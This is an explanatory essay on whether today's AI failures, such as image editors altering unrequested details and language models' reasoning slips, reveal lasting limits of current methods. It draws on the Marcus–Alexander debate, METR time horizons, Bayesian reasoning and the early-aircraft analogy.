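# Do Today's AI Failures Show What Future AI Cannot Do? The Argument from Engineering Progress and Early Aircraft

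## What a failure today can and cannot tell us

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can complete programming jobs that take a skilled engineer several hours, but they also fail at tasks that most people find easy. A simple-task failure is a wrong output on an easy task. Since at least 2020, critics and enthusiasts have argued about what such failures mean for future systems. Some expect engineers to fix them through routine improvements, while others think they reveal something that current methods of building AI cannot do.

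Image-editing models sometimes change parts of a picture they weren't asked to change. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows two examples from Qwen-Image-Edit, a model that edits pictures according to written instructions. When asked to remove something else from a photograph with an elephant in it, the model also moved the elephant. When asked to add something to a portrait, it also beautified the person. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar failures, in which a model asked to add glasses also changes the hair and skin, and a model asked to recolour a car also redraws the background.

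Telling the model what to leave alone does not fully solve the problem. One sample instruction in OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* asks the model to remove a flower from a man's hand and adds "Do not change anything else." OpenAI warns in the same guide that repeated edits can still change details the user meant to keep, a mistake that a person editing a printed picture with scissors and glue would not make.

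### Four claims that a failure might support

Having seen the elephant move, one might conclude any of the following:

1. This system is unreliable now.
2. Its successor will make the same mistake.
3. The method has a low ceiling.
4. No machine will ever do the task.

A method is a way of building systems, such as training large neural networks on text and pictures, rather than any one system built that way. Its ceiling is the highest performance it can reach, however much engineers improve it. People easily move from the claims at the top of this list to those at the bottom, which need much stronger evidence.

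Even a claim about today's system needs more evidence than one picture. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds over repeated attempts and small changes to the task, so measuring it requires running the edit many times and counting the successes. OpenAI similarly tells customers who are switching between its image models to repeat their requests and to test whole sequences of edits as well as single steps.

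A forecast about the successor needs some history. In March 2025 OpenAI put an image generator into its GPT-4o model, and The Express Tribune (2025) reported that OpenAI acknowledged limitations, including that an edit to one part of a picture might alter other parts. OpenAI promised in its launch post, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), to work on the known limitations by improving the model. GPT Image 2.5 comes after three earlier numbered models, and OpenAI credits it with more precise editing while still warning about unwanted changes. Anyone who predicted in 2025 that the successors would still make such changes was therefore right, and anyone who predicted that they would make them less often may well have been right too, but nobody can tell how much less often without a failure rate for each version.

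A low ceiling is harder to establish, because we can observe only how well the systems have done so far. The two research groups disagree about the cause of this failure. He and colleagues blame the design, which has no part that restricts where in the picture an edit may happen, while Chen and colleagues blame the training, which did not include an explicit goal of leaving the rest of the picture alone. Both groups propose a repair that keeps the underlying model, which suggests that they regard the failure as fixable. A critic could fairly reply that the device He and colleagues add to mark off part of the picture is the sort of extra mechanism the method was missing.

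The elephant example does not support the claim that no machine will do the task. When part of a picture must stay identical to the pixel, OpenAI advises pasting the approved edit into the original image. Ordinary software can do this and keep the remaining pixels exactly the same.

For more ambitious tasks, the claim faces an argument that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) makes in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. If thinking is a kind of computation, then a computer that simulated Albert Einstein's brain neuron by neuron could do whatever Einstein did, so whether a machine can be that clever is "merely" a question of engineering. Aaronson acknowledges that the argument depends on thinking being computation. The psychologist Steven Pinker, his opponent in the debate, did not attack that premise. He objected to the method, answering that nobody is reverse-engineering Einstein's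 brain and that current AI is not heading in that direction. Most of the serious disagreement is likewise about how far current methods can go and what later systems could do.

### Working like a mind, and doing the job

Pinker's main contribution to the debate was to separate two questions that people tend to ask together. He was discussing GPT-3, a text model that OpenAI released in 2020, and the mistakes that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had gotten it to make. Whether the model thinks and speaks the way a person does is a question for cognitive science, while whether building bigger models of the same sort is the way to get better AI is a question for engineers.

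Pinker points out that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training text, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. This is strong evidence that GPT-3 does not learn language as a child does, but very weak evidence about how well a later model will write, since a machine can equal or beat a natural system while working differently.

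Pinker grants that if a model fails at something people find easy, perhaps it lacks some mechanism that people have. The failure is only weak evidence of this, because the model might also learn to do the task without that mechanism, or might just need more training. Pinker adds that even a model free of GPT-3's blunders would not show that human language works the way the model does.

He doubted that scaling would fix those blunders. In support, he wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well the program could fake one, and he attributed this to its having no way to represent intentions. People now use its successors for both jobs. Whether those successors represent intentions is still an open question, but it turned out to be a poor guide to what people could get them to do.

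### Training, scaling and time horizons

A neural network is, in effect, a very large formula full of adjustable numbers called parameters. Marcus's *What does it mean when an AI fails?* quotes a 2020 review by Marcus and Davis that gives GPT-3's total as 175 billion. Training begins with the parameters set more or less at random. For a text model, a computer feeds a passage into the formula, which produces a guess at the next word. The computer measures the error, works out which way to adjust each parameter to reduce it, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Developers usually follow this with further training that rewards the outputs people want. Image models learn from pictures and text by a similar process of guess and correction.

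No one writes a rule about elephants. If a model leaves the background unchanged, it does so because training pushed its parameters towards values that have that effect. An engineer cannot open the formula and find the line that went wrong, which is one reason a failure is so hard to interpret. The same wrong picture could come from too little training, from training that rewarded something slightly different from what was wanted, or from a design that cannot produce the right picture.

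Scaling means improving a method with more computation, more data and larger networks, without changing its basic design. New models seldom differ from their predecessors in scale alone. They may also have better data, a different final round of training and some new parts, so when a new model succeeds where the old one failed, scaling may or may not be the reason.

Researchers need a common measure to track progress across models that differ this much. The best known is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which a system is expected to succeed at a stated rate. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks, each with a measured or estimated human time. Each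 model typically tries each task eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the success rate crosses a chosen level, such as 50%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time at software tasks that would take a human engineer about five hours.

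A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. It does not guarantee that a model can do every shorter job unsupervised. In a separate note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) adds that horizons differ hugely between fields, and that those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the gains continue and are getting harder to measure. A model can have a long horizon in software and still displace an elephant when editing a picture, because the horizon does not measure picture editing.

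### How far a failure should move a belief

We can weigh a failure as evidence using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying our starting odds for the first hypothesis against its rival by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose someone gives even odds to a method having a low ceiling or a high one, and a model then fails an easy task. If the ceiling is low, such a failure was very likely, say 0.95. But immature systems fail at all sorts of things, so it was also likely if the ceiling is high, say 0.90. The failure therefore multiplies the odds of a low ceiling by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises belief in a low ceiling from 50% to about 51%.

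Now suppose that the failure survives several generations of models, despite serious efforts to remove it. Under a low ceiling that has a probability of 0.8, and under a high one only 0.1. The ratio is 8, and belief rises to 8/9, or about 89%. The same assumptions also fix what to think if things go the other way:

| Observation | Probability if ceiling is low | Probability if ceiling is high | Likelihood ratio | Belief in low ceiling, from 50% |
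|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails today | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| The model succeeds today | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 33% |
| The failure survives several generations | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.00 | 89% |
| The failure disappears | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 18% |

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The result also depends on the initial belief. Someone who began with only a 20% belief in the low ceiling would end at about 21% after a single failure and about 67% after a stubborn one.

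Collecting more examples does not solve this problem. Twenty failures, each with a ratio of 1.06, would move an undecided person to about 75%, but only if the failures were independent. Twenty pictures with shifted backgrounds probably share one cause, so those after the first few add almost no evidence.

Repairs can be just as uninformative as failures. Scott Alexander makes this point against his own side in *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. ELIZA, an early chatbot, did not keep track of where it was in a conversation, so a "Hello" in the middle of a long exchange would make it start over. A second version could easily fix that and still have nothing like human intelligence. Such a narrow fault was likely to be fixed however limited AI's potential, so the fix should barely change anyone's view of what future AI can do.

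The main dispute is over which row of the table actual failures belong in. Alexander tried Marcus's published test questions on a newer model, found that most of them now worked, and concluded that the failures were disappearing. Marcus accepted that many of the examples had improved, but replied that what matters is whether the general fault comes back under new wording, and he thought it did. Unwanted changes in edited photographs are hard to place for a different reason. They have persisted through several models, which suggests the row with the ratio of 8. But if Chen and colleagues are right that nobody had explicitly trained image-editing models to leave the rest of the picture alone, the "serious efforts" in that row had hardly begun.

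### Flight, and the three positions

Prominent scientists doubted that people would ever build a practical flying machine, and the Wright brothers flew in December 1903. Both sides of the argument about AI now cite this story, one to show that the doubters were wrong and the other to show that flight required new ideas. Aaronson and Pinker also mention aeroplanes, but they use them to make a more modest point on which they agree, that a machine can match nature without copying it.

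There are three competing views of AI's failures. The first is that they are temporary, and that ordinary improvements to present methods will remove them as they removed earlier ones. The second, Marcus's, is that they show that the method lacks something, so individual examples may disappear but the general fault will persist until somebody changes the design. The third is that reliability comes slowly, so a system may be able to do a task long before anyone can depend on it. METR gives some support to this last view by noting that certain jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real research tasks that models complete at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied.

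## The case that today's failures are temporary

People who expect AI's mistakes to disappear mostly argue from past progress, without claiming to know how a mind works. Critics have published lists of AI failures for years, and later models have answered most of the listed questions correctly. The optimists see no reason why the current list should be different.

### The cycle of failure and repair

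In June 2022 Alexander wrote about DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model that drew pictures from written descriptions and got confused when a description had several parts. He guessed that a few months of research would solve most of the problems. A commenter named Vitor replied that the failures were "the very heart of the issue", because the model had no internal picture of the world, and that truly solving them would be as hard as building a full human-level intelligence. The two bet $100 on it, and Alexander's *My Bet* on Astral Codex Ten explains why he was willing to. He had noticed a cycle:

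1. Someone releases an AI that does amazing things.
2. A critic, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks that it fails, and argues that they require true intelligence, which a mere pattern-matcher lacks.
3. A few months or years later, someone builds a bigger pattern-matcher that does those tasks just fine.
4. The critics find slightly less trivial tasks that the new model fails, and make the same argument about those.

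In January 2020, for example, Marcus gave GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, a story in which someone puts two trophies on a table and then adds another. Asked for the total, the model answered five. The version of GPT-3 that Alexander tried in 2022 answered three. By then Marcus and Davis were asking harder questions, such as how to get a dining table through a doorway too narrow for it. The original GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half, and the 2022 version suggested taking the legs off the table.

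Alexander calls himself a "dumb pattern-matcher" working from only a tiny number of past cases. Those cases led him to expect that DALL-E 3 would be a lot bigger, otherwise basically the same, and free of these problems.

Alexander acknowledges that this proves little. Marcus might be right that people have some kind of intelligence that no descendant of GPT will ever have. Alexander makes the same concession about ELIZA, even if its fault disappears through a general upgrade rather than a programmer's patch for that one complaint. But he objects that Marcus's examples have no bearing on that hidden quality, since the next model or two gets them right.

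Marcus replied that the argument was true within its limits. He offered his own bet that, within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander turned it down in a follow-up post on Astral Codex Ten because he also expected them to find lots of failures. He had predicted only that the particular mistakes people were complaining about would mostly go away.

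The follow-up also makes a bolder argument, questioning why the improvement should stop short of human ability. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about a hundred billion. Nobody knows the equivalent number for a human brain, but Alexander suggests 100 trillion, which he calls the irresponsible answer. By that estimate, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and could reason a little, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and could reason noticeably better. Alexander finds it strange to conclude from this progression that no network of this kind will ever match the brain. Marcus accepts that each model improves on the last, and he hasn't named a type of reasoning problem that future models will never solve.

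Marcus answers that the mistakes are too silly for a system that has a model of the world. So Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% of them right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. The child has all the parts of the brain that adults have, but runs the same processes less well. One child's answers to a short list of questions are weak evidence, and a child and a network could easily make similar mistakes for different reasons. Still, the child is a fair counterexample to the idea that anything that makes silly mistakes must lack a faculty.

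Alexander was much more confident that language models would improve than that their training method alone would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to handle roughly the range of tasks that people can. He gave a 97% chance that, before 2030, there would be a language model that Marcus himself would admit was significantly better, and a 66% chance that there would be one that made few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. He gave a 90% chance that AGI would descend in some important way from the kind of neural-network training behind GPT-3, but only a 40% chance that it would do so without another paradigm shift.

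Alexander won the bet with Vitor in June 2025. In Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, he also asked the winning model to draw a harder scene, in which a fox in lipstick holds a basketball under its arm and reads a newspaper while a raven on its shoulder holds a key in its mouth. The model couldn't get it quite right. This is step 4 of the cycle, although here the optimist supplied the harder test instead of the critic. Alexander expects a solution once models can draw part of a picture, check the instructions and continue. He concedes that this may take new skills, such as planning, and that engineers might have to add them by hand.

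That is quite different from a model that is bigger but otherwise basically the same. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, also changed more than size. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a 2025 post defending the optimists, explains that these models do better because they can double-check their work. It adds that they are still language models, "just with a bunch of extra reinforcement learning", which is training that rewards successful outputs. So the record is better evidence that failures get fixed within a year or two than that making models bigger is what fixes them.

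### Looking at the rate instead of the mistakes

The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser made a related argument in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025). He argues that people see AI make mistakes at a task and conclude that it will remain unable to do it, when the rate of improvement would be a better guide.

Two systems might each fail half the time at jobs that take a person an hour. If one could only handle jobs that take a few minutes a year ago, and the other has been stuck at an hour for five years, we should make different forecasts for them, even if their mistakes today look identical.

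This version has an advantage over Alexander's. His cycle depends on which failures critics publish and which ones people retest, whereas testing on a fixed set of tasks records successes and failures alike. But the argument then depends on which tasks are chosen. Schrittwieser relies on METR's time horizons and on GDPval, an OpenAI test of realistic job tasks from across the US economy.

Both have drawn criticism. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls many of METR's tasks extremely unrealistic and notes that METR itself lists systematic differences from real work. A computer can score every task automatically, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments. No task involves interacting with other autonomous agents, and limits on resources are loose. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) praises the care that went into GDPval, which drew on hundreds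 of experts, but still uses it as an example of why trying to predict job automation from benchmarks is "fundamentally flawed".

These criticisms mean that a rising score might reflect growing skill at tidy, checkable tasks, while the failures people complain about happen in messier ones. They don't show that progress is slow. Expecting too little of AI on tidy tasks has been a mistake. Cotra, who works at METR and has admitted underestimating AI more than once, guessed in 2026 that the time horizon on such software tasks would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She also wondered whether the measure still means much at that length.

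### Birds, brains and aeroplanes

Evidence of improvement won't persuade someone who thinks brains have a vital ingredient that neural networks lack. Daniel Kokotajlo addressed this objection in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He disputed the claim that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on a vast scale, must be far away because the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient.

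He imagines two people, Shorty, who expects such AI soon, and Longs, who doesn't. They have the same argument twice, once about AI and once about flight in the late 1800s:

| Step in the argument | Flying machines | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shorty's reason for hope | Birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so a winged machine could do it too | Brains are giant neural networks, so a giant artificial network could match them |
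| Differences that worry Longs | Birds flap, while machines have propellers and fixed wings; feathers and tiny eddies may matter | Brains seem to learn by a different rule; other cells and chemicals in them may matter |
| Shorty's key variable | Engine power for a given weight | Size of the network and length of its training |
| Shorty's milestone | Engines match bird muscle | Engineers can train a brain-sized network for as long as a human lifetime |
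| What Longs says nobody understands | How birds soar without flapping, and how they steer | How brains learn from so little data |

Shorty expects the remaining details to take at most a few years after the milestone. Longs thinks this is far too short, given that evolution needed billions of generations. Shorty was right about flight, since aeroplanes arrived around the time engines matched bird muscle, according to Kokotajlo's data.

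Kokotajlo argues that more engine power makes it easier to find an aircraft design that works, because crude and wasteful designs become good enough. Likewise, if human-level AI proves too hard to build with a brain-sized network, engineers can try one ten times larger, train it ten times longer, and repeat if necessary. He doesn't think more power rescues a bad design, though. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine still wouldn't have worked with an engine a hundred times stronger.

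His example of a crude design was unfortunate. He described a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity, and he later conceded that the low centre of gravity wouldn't help. Plentiful power would have got the craft off the ground, but its builder would still have had to control it, which was one of Longs's concerns.

The argument about the brain's complexity is stronger. Kokotajlo argues that human brains would look just as they do now even if a simple network ten times their size could do everything they do. A brain ten times bigger would need ten times the energy and would hardly fit through the birth canal. A childhood ten times longer would give an animal many more chances to be eaten before it grew up. Evolution would therefore favor a small brain full of instincts and special-purpose parts, whether or not a big, simple one would have worked. Since we would see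 an intricate brain in either case, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the intricacy is almost no evidence of how hard AI is to build.

A sceptic who points to something that brains have and AI lacks must therefore argue for two further claims:

1. Transformative AI probably needs this property.
2. Engineers probably won't work out how to supply it soon after networks reach the required size and training time.

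Kokotajlo applies the conditions to data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples, which is the gap Pinker pointed to when he compared GPT-3 with a three-year-old. The argument is bad if it rests only on the observations that people learn from much less data than AI does and that a person who learned so inefficiently would be severely disabled. A bird that used energy as wastefully as an aeroplane would probably die quickly, but aeroplanes work fine.

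To meet the first condition, the sceptic has to say which jobs require fast learning. Call centres and lorry driving generate plenty of data, so a slow learner can master them, but automating them wouldn't transform the world. Automating corporate management, military leadership and chip design might. An AI that needed far more experience than a person to learn these jobs would make a lot of serious mistakes along the way, and by the time it had finished, the world might have changed enough to make its skills obsolete.

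The second condition is harder to establish. Researchers have tried for decades to make machines learn from less data. Larger networks need fewer examples, but the sceptic can extend that trend and find that networks a few orders of magnitude bigger would still need more than people do. An automated search for a better design might take many generations of large populations, as it did for evolution. Efficient learning doesn't seem to require a brain-sized network, so if small networks still can't learn efficiently after decades of effort, large ones probably won't within another decade.

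Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but doesn't accept it. He made up its factual claims to be plausible without checking them, and some looked false to him. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible argument about energy efficiency or flight control, but aircraft didn't need enough efficiency for it to matter, and control wasn't hard enough to matter either.

Five years later the gap in data efficiency is still there. A startup called Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million to close it, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. It has an interest in the gap being large, but even a much smaller one would favour the sceptic on the second condition. The first condition looks more doubtful than it did in 2021, because models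 that learn this inefficiently have completed software jobs that take an engineer hours. Running a company or an army would be a better test of that condition, and success at programming doesn't show whether models could do either.

Kokotajlo calls the flight precedent "weak evidence" and wants someone to investigate other cases in which people tried to build something with an obvious biological counterpart. If flight proved typical, he says, that would be strong evidence for his side. He also acknowledges that he gave no argument for treating size and training time as AI's key variables, an assumption the analogy depends on.

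Some precedents are less encouraging. Physicists have known for decades that nuclear fusion needs high temperature and pressure and good control of the hot gas, and stars prove that the process works. But someone in the 1960s who reasoned like Shorty and expected the details of a power station to take a few years would have been wrong, because there still isn't one. Flight may also be unusually easy to copy, given that birds, bats, insects and pterosaurs all evolved it separately, while human-level intelligence evolved once.

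### From the next repair to the ceiling

Suppose critics publish ten failures and engineers fix all ten. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula in probability, gives a rough estimate of what to expect next. It assumes that every failure has the same unknown chance of being fixed, and that all values of that chance are equally likely at the start. After n fixes in a row, the probability that engineers will also fix all of the next m failures is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

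After ten fixes, the probability that the next failure will also be fixed is 11/12, or 92%. The probability falls to 11/21, or 52%, for fixing all of the next ten failures, and to 11/111, or about 10%, for fixing all of the next hundred.

Real failures differ in difficulty, and critics move on to harder ones each time, so the early repairs make the remaining failures look easier to fix than they are. A repair is also evidence only against supposed limits that would have ruled out the repaired task. GPT-3's success with the trophies refuted the claim that a language model could never add one to two, but it had almost no bearing on whether one could run a business. In the optimists' favour, a single new model often fixes many published failures at once, without anyone having worked on them individually, which is better evidence of general improvement than the same number of separate patches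 would be.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander agrees that every exponential trend eventually flattens into an S-curve, and he gives the airspeed record as an example. Engineers pushed each type of engine to its limits and then moved to a better type, until they reached about 3,500 km/h and nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one. But he objects to the assumption that the flattening starts now. Solar power, for example, kept growing even as forecasters repeatedly predicted that its growth was about to level off.

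Alexander recommends Lindy's Law for trends that we don't understand at all. This is the rule of thumb that things last about as long again as they have lasted already. In his version, a trend that has run for s years has an s / (s + t) chance of lasting at least t more. Counting from 2019, AI scaling has run for seven years, so the chance that it ends within two is 2/9, or 22%. The same formula gives a 50% chance that it ends within seven years and a 74% chance that it ends within twenty, so by the optimists' own rule, scaling will probably level off within a couple of decades. Alexander would reply that many failures could disappear before then.

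We do know, however, that AI is getting expensive. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, retells a story about the Boeing 747. In the 1960s, after years of steady gains in speed, Boeing's main focus was a supersonic airliner and the 747 was a side project. Some sixty years later, airliners still largely resemble the 747, because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing wasn't worth the extra cost and noise.

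Raffel cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model rises about fivefold each year. At that rate, a cost of $10 billion would pass $6 trillion in four years. Developers might therefore stop while the method could still improve, leaving some failures in place because fixing them would be too expensive. But Epoch AI also reports that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months, so a fix that is too expensive this year may be affordable in three years.

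Alexander also argues, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, that a new method could arrive soon if the present one reaches its limits. Researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Applying Lindy's Law to the nine years since then, he gets a 25% chance of an equally important invention within the next three. Developers could immediately use it to train systems in the data centres they have already built. The estimate is a guess based on very few inventions, and relying on a new one means giving up the claim that scaling alone will remove the failures. Marcus expects the first AGI to combine the insights of deep learning with something else. If such a system arrived in 2029 and no longer made today's mistakes, those mistakes would have been temporary, even though Marcus was right that deep learning alone was not enough.

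## The case that failures show what the method lacks

Marcus and Davis treat a wrong answer as a sign of an underlying problem, so they aren't reassured when a newer model correctly answers one of their published questions. The problem can remain even when that wrong answer no longer appears.

Marcus gives an example from 2022, when people had found that GPT-3 did better on some tests if they added "Let's think step by step" to the question. Davis told the model that Sally's cow died yesterday, asked when the cow would be alive again, and added the phrase. GPT-3 allowed a few hours for burying the cow and nine months for the birth of a new one, and answered that the cow would be alive again in nine months at the earliest. OpenAI could easily have trained it to give the right answer about Sally's cow, but the model might still have made the same mistake about a dead goldfish.

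### A missing model of the world

In 2020 Marcus and Davis sorted GPT-3's mistakes by subject: biology, physical objects, social situations, practical problems, and keeping track of people and things, with a further category for non sequiturs. Marcus attributes the mistakes to one underlying fault, a lack of "cognitive models of the world".

A cognitive model, in this sense, is an internal record of what exists, what state it is in and what could change it. Someone with such a record keeps the cow marked as dead, because nothing in the story could revive it. On Marcus's account, GPT-3 had learned only how people string words together. He thinks later models make fewer mistakes because they have more text to learn from and so are more likely to have seen something like the question before, but that they still lack a cognitive model. He thought it might take three paragraphs to trip up GPT-4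 instead of one.

This diagnosis is hard to confirm because a poor model of the world would cause many of the same mistakes as no model at all. If training were slowly improving a rough model, mistakes would also become rarer and increasingly limited to longer, stranger questions. Telling the two apart would take many carefully varied questions, and Marcus and Davis had few. OpenAI hadn't given them early access, so they relied on other people's accounts and got about 150 examples from GPT-3 and 14 from DALL-E 2. Marcus says such testing can produce only "a pretty good hunch".

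Marcus is also more careful about what failures show than his critics suggest. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), he calls them "evidence (not proof)" that researchers should consider alternatives. He reasons that developers had already tried hard to make scaling work, with a bigger budget than almost any project in history. This puts his argument in the row of the earlier table with the ratio of 8. He also cites BIG-bench, a study with 442 authors, which found that larger models improved on some measures and not on others. The study concluded that further progress "will require new approaches, rather than scale alone".

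Aaronson asked Marcus to name something that GPT-10 would still do badly if nobody added any new ideas. Marcus answered that a bigger GPT-3 with no extras couldn't read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. He said he would post a YouTube video admitting he was wrong if it could. This is a clear prediction, but nobody is likely to test it, because developers kept adding extras. For the same reason, a current model that discusses novels brilliantly wouldn't disprove it.

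### Adding symbols

Marcus's preferred remedy is symbolic reasoning, in which a program stores facts as explicit statements and applies rules to them. One rule might be that a dead animal stays dead. The program could apply it to cows, goldfish and animals it had never come across, without needing examples of each.

In the 1980s, researchers tried building AI mainly out of such rules, in programs called expert systems. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) explains in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that these programs coped badly with new situations because the experts who wrote the rules relied on common sense that they never wrote down. Marcus therefore wants a hybrid, in which a neural network would handle language and pictures while a symbolic part would store statements in a long-term memory, retrieve them and compare them. He points to Jurassic-X, a system from AI21 that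 combined a language model with symbolic tools and reduced some errors of this kind, including confusion between old and new information.

In 2022 Marcus put the probability that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90% and the probability that it needs symbols at 80%. Alexander put them at 60% and 34%. If adding symbols counts as a paradigm shift, Marcus's numbers imply that if a shift is needed, there is an 89% chance (0.80 / 0.90) that symbols are at least part of it. The mistakes can't support that much confidence. GPT-3 might have said the same thing about the cow because it lacked a body, a better memory, or more training. Marcus admits that he could be right about needing a shift and wrong about which one.

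It may also be hard to tell which side has won the argument. Marcus imagines a successful AGI that is half language model and half CYC, a huge hand-built store of common-sense facts. Fans of language models would declare victory, while he would claim a moral victory for hybrids.

The forum post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes asking early-2025 models for the shortest solution to a sliding puzzle with nine squares and six pieces. Claude 3.7 made illegal moves, and pieces vanished and reappeared in its description of the board. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum, but an online solver needed only 15. Claude did better when the author first asked how to solve such puzzles in general. It named a suitable algorithm and, when then given the actual puzzle, wrote and ran a program that found a 15-move solution.

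A program that searches through board positions uses a classic form of symbolic reasoning. Marcus could say that the network needed symbols to solve the puzzle. An optimist could reply that the network wrote the symbolic part itself, whereas people built CYC by hand.

The post also takes the symptom argument further than Marcus does. Its author expects that AI companies could easily train models to do every task on the list, and says that this would be "zero evidence" that the models could reach AGI. On this view, the tasks matter only because the models hadn't been specially trained for them. If their other training had taught them to handle new problems, they should have managed anyway.

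If failure counts in favour of a theory, success generally has to count against it, at least a little. The author can reasonably ignore later success on these puzzles, since publishing them gave companies a chance to train on them. That reason doesn't apply to new, unpublished puzzles of the same difficulty. If models regularly solved those at the first attempt, the author should become less confident that models can't generalise.

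### The monkey in the tree

Long before neural networks could write, critics were attacking the assumption that each new model is at least a step closer to human-level AI. Even an optimist who accepts the points above might make that assumption. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called it the first-step fallacy, a term coined by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell quotes him describing it as the claim that AI research has been "inching along a continuum" since it began, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

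The monkey gets steadily higher until it reaches the top of the tree. The mistake is to measure its altitude and assume that a Moon landing needs only more of it.

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, fits the comparison well. Unlike a good human player, it couldn't adapt to a small change in the rules, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out (Brooks (2017)). Journalists still later hailed it as the first step of an AI revolution.

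An older example helps the sceptics less. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Mitchell rightly cites this as an example of absurd overconfidence. Eleven years later Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problem, and funding for AI research soon fell. Yet the perceptron did lead to several things on the Navy's list. It was an ancestor of the networks that now talk, write and describe pictures, though developing them took more than half a century and required new ideas.

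Calling something a first step is therefore a fallacy only if the early success is the only reason to believe it. Critics of Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* argued that GPT-3 offered a better reason. Ngo (2021), in a comment on the paper, agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data and tasks with little. But he thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, because it could learn a new task from a few examples. Another reader, in *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, accepted that the fallacy was real and guessed that GPT-3 had 1% of general intelligence, compared with 0.001% for a chess program. Those numbers are more or less invented, but they reflect a sensible point, that success at many different tasks is better evidence of a first step than success at one.

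Another argument in Mitchell's paper bears more directly on failures at simple tasks. People wrongly assume that what is easy for them is easy in general. Hans Moravec, another roboticist, explained that perception and movement feel easy to us because they evolved over a billion years, and we don't notice how complex they are. Deliberate reasoning evolved much more recently and is often easier for machines.

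A task that seems simple may be one of the hardest for a machine. This supports the sceptic, because the remaining failures may not be minor problems that the next model will fix. But it also greatly weakens the objection that a child could do the task. A child's abilities draw on a billion years of evolution, and a machine's failure to match them doesn't show that it is bad at everything else.

### Jagged intelligence

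Mitchell wrote in 2021 that researchers were still debating whether more layers and more data could produce real understanding, or whether something more fundamental was missing. She returned to the question in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026. She gives AI systems full credit for earning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helping to solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, but she says their odd, unhumanlike failures haven't gone away.

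One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, whatever the size of the kiwis. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems altered like this than on the originals. The experiment shows what was wrong with those models, which are now old, but we can't infer from it how often a 2026 model would make the same mistake.

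Mitchell argues more broadly that a person who has one skill usually has similar ones, while an AI system often doesn't. In 2017, Brooks described the same problem as confusing performance with competence. If a person tells us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume they also know whether a three-month-old baby could play and whether anyone can eat a Frisbee. The image-labelling systems of the time could produce the caption but couldn't answer either question.

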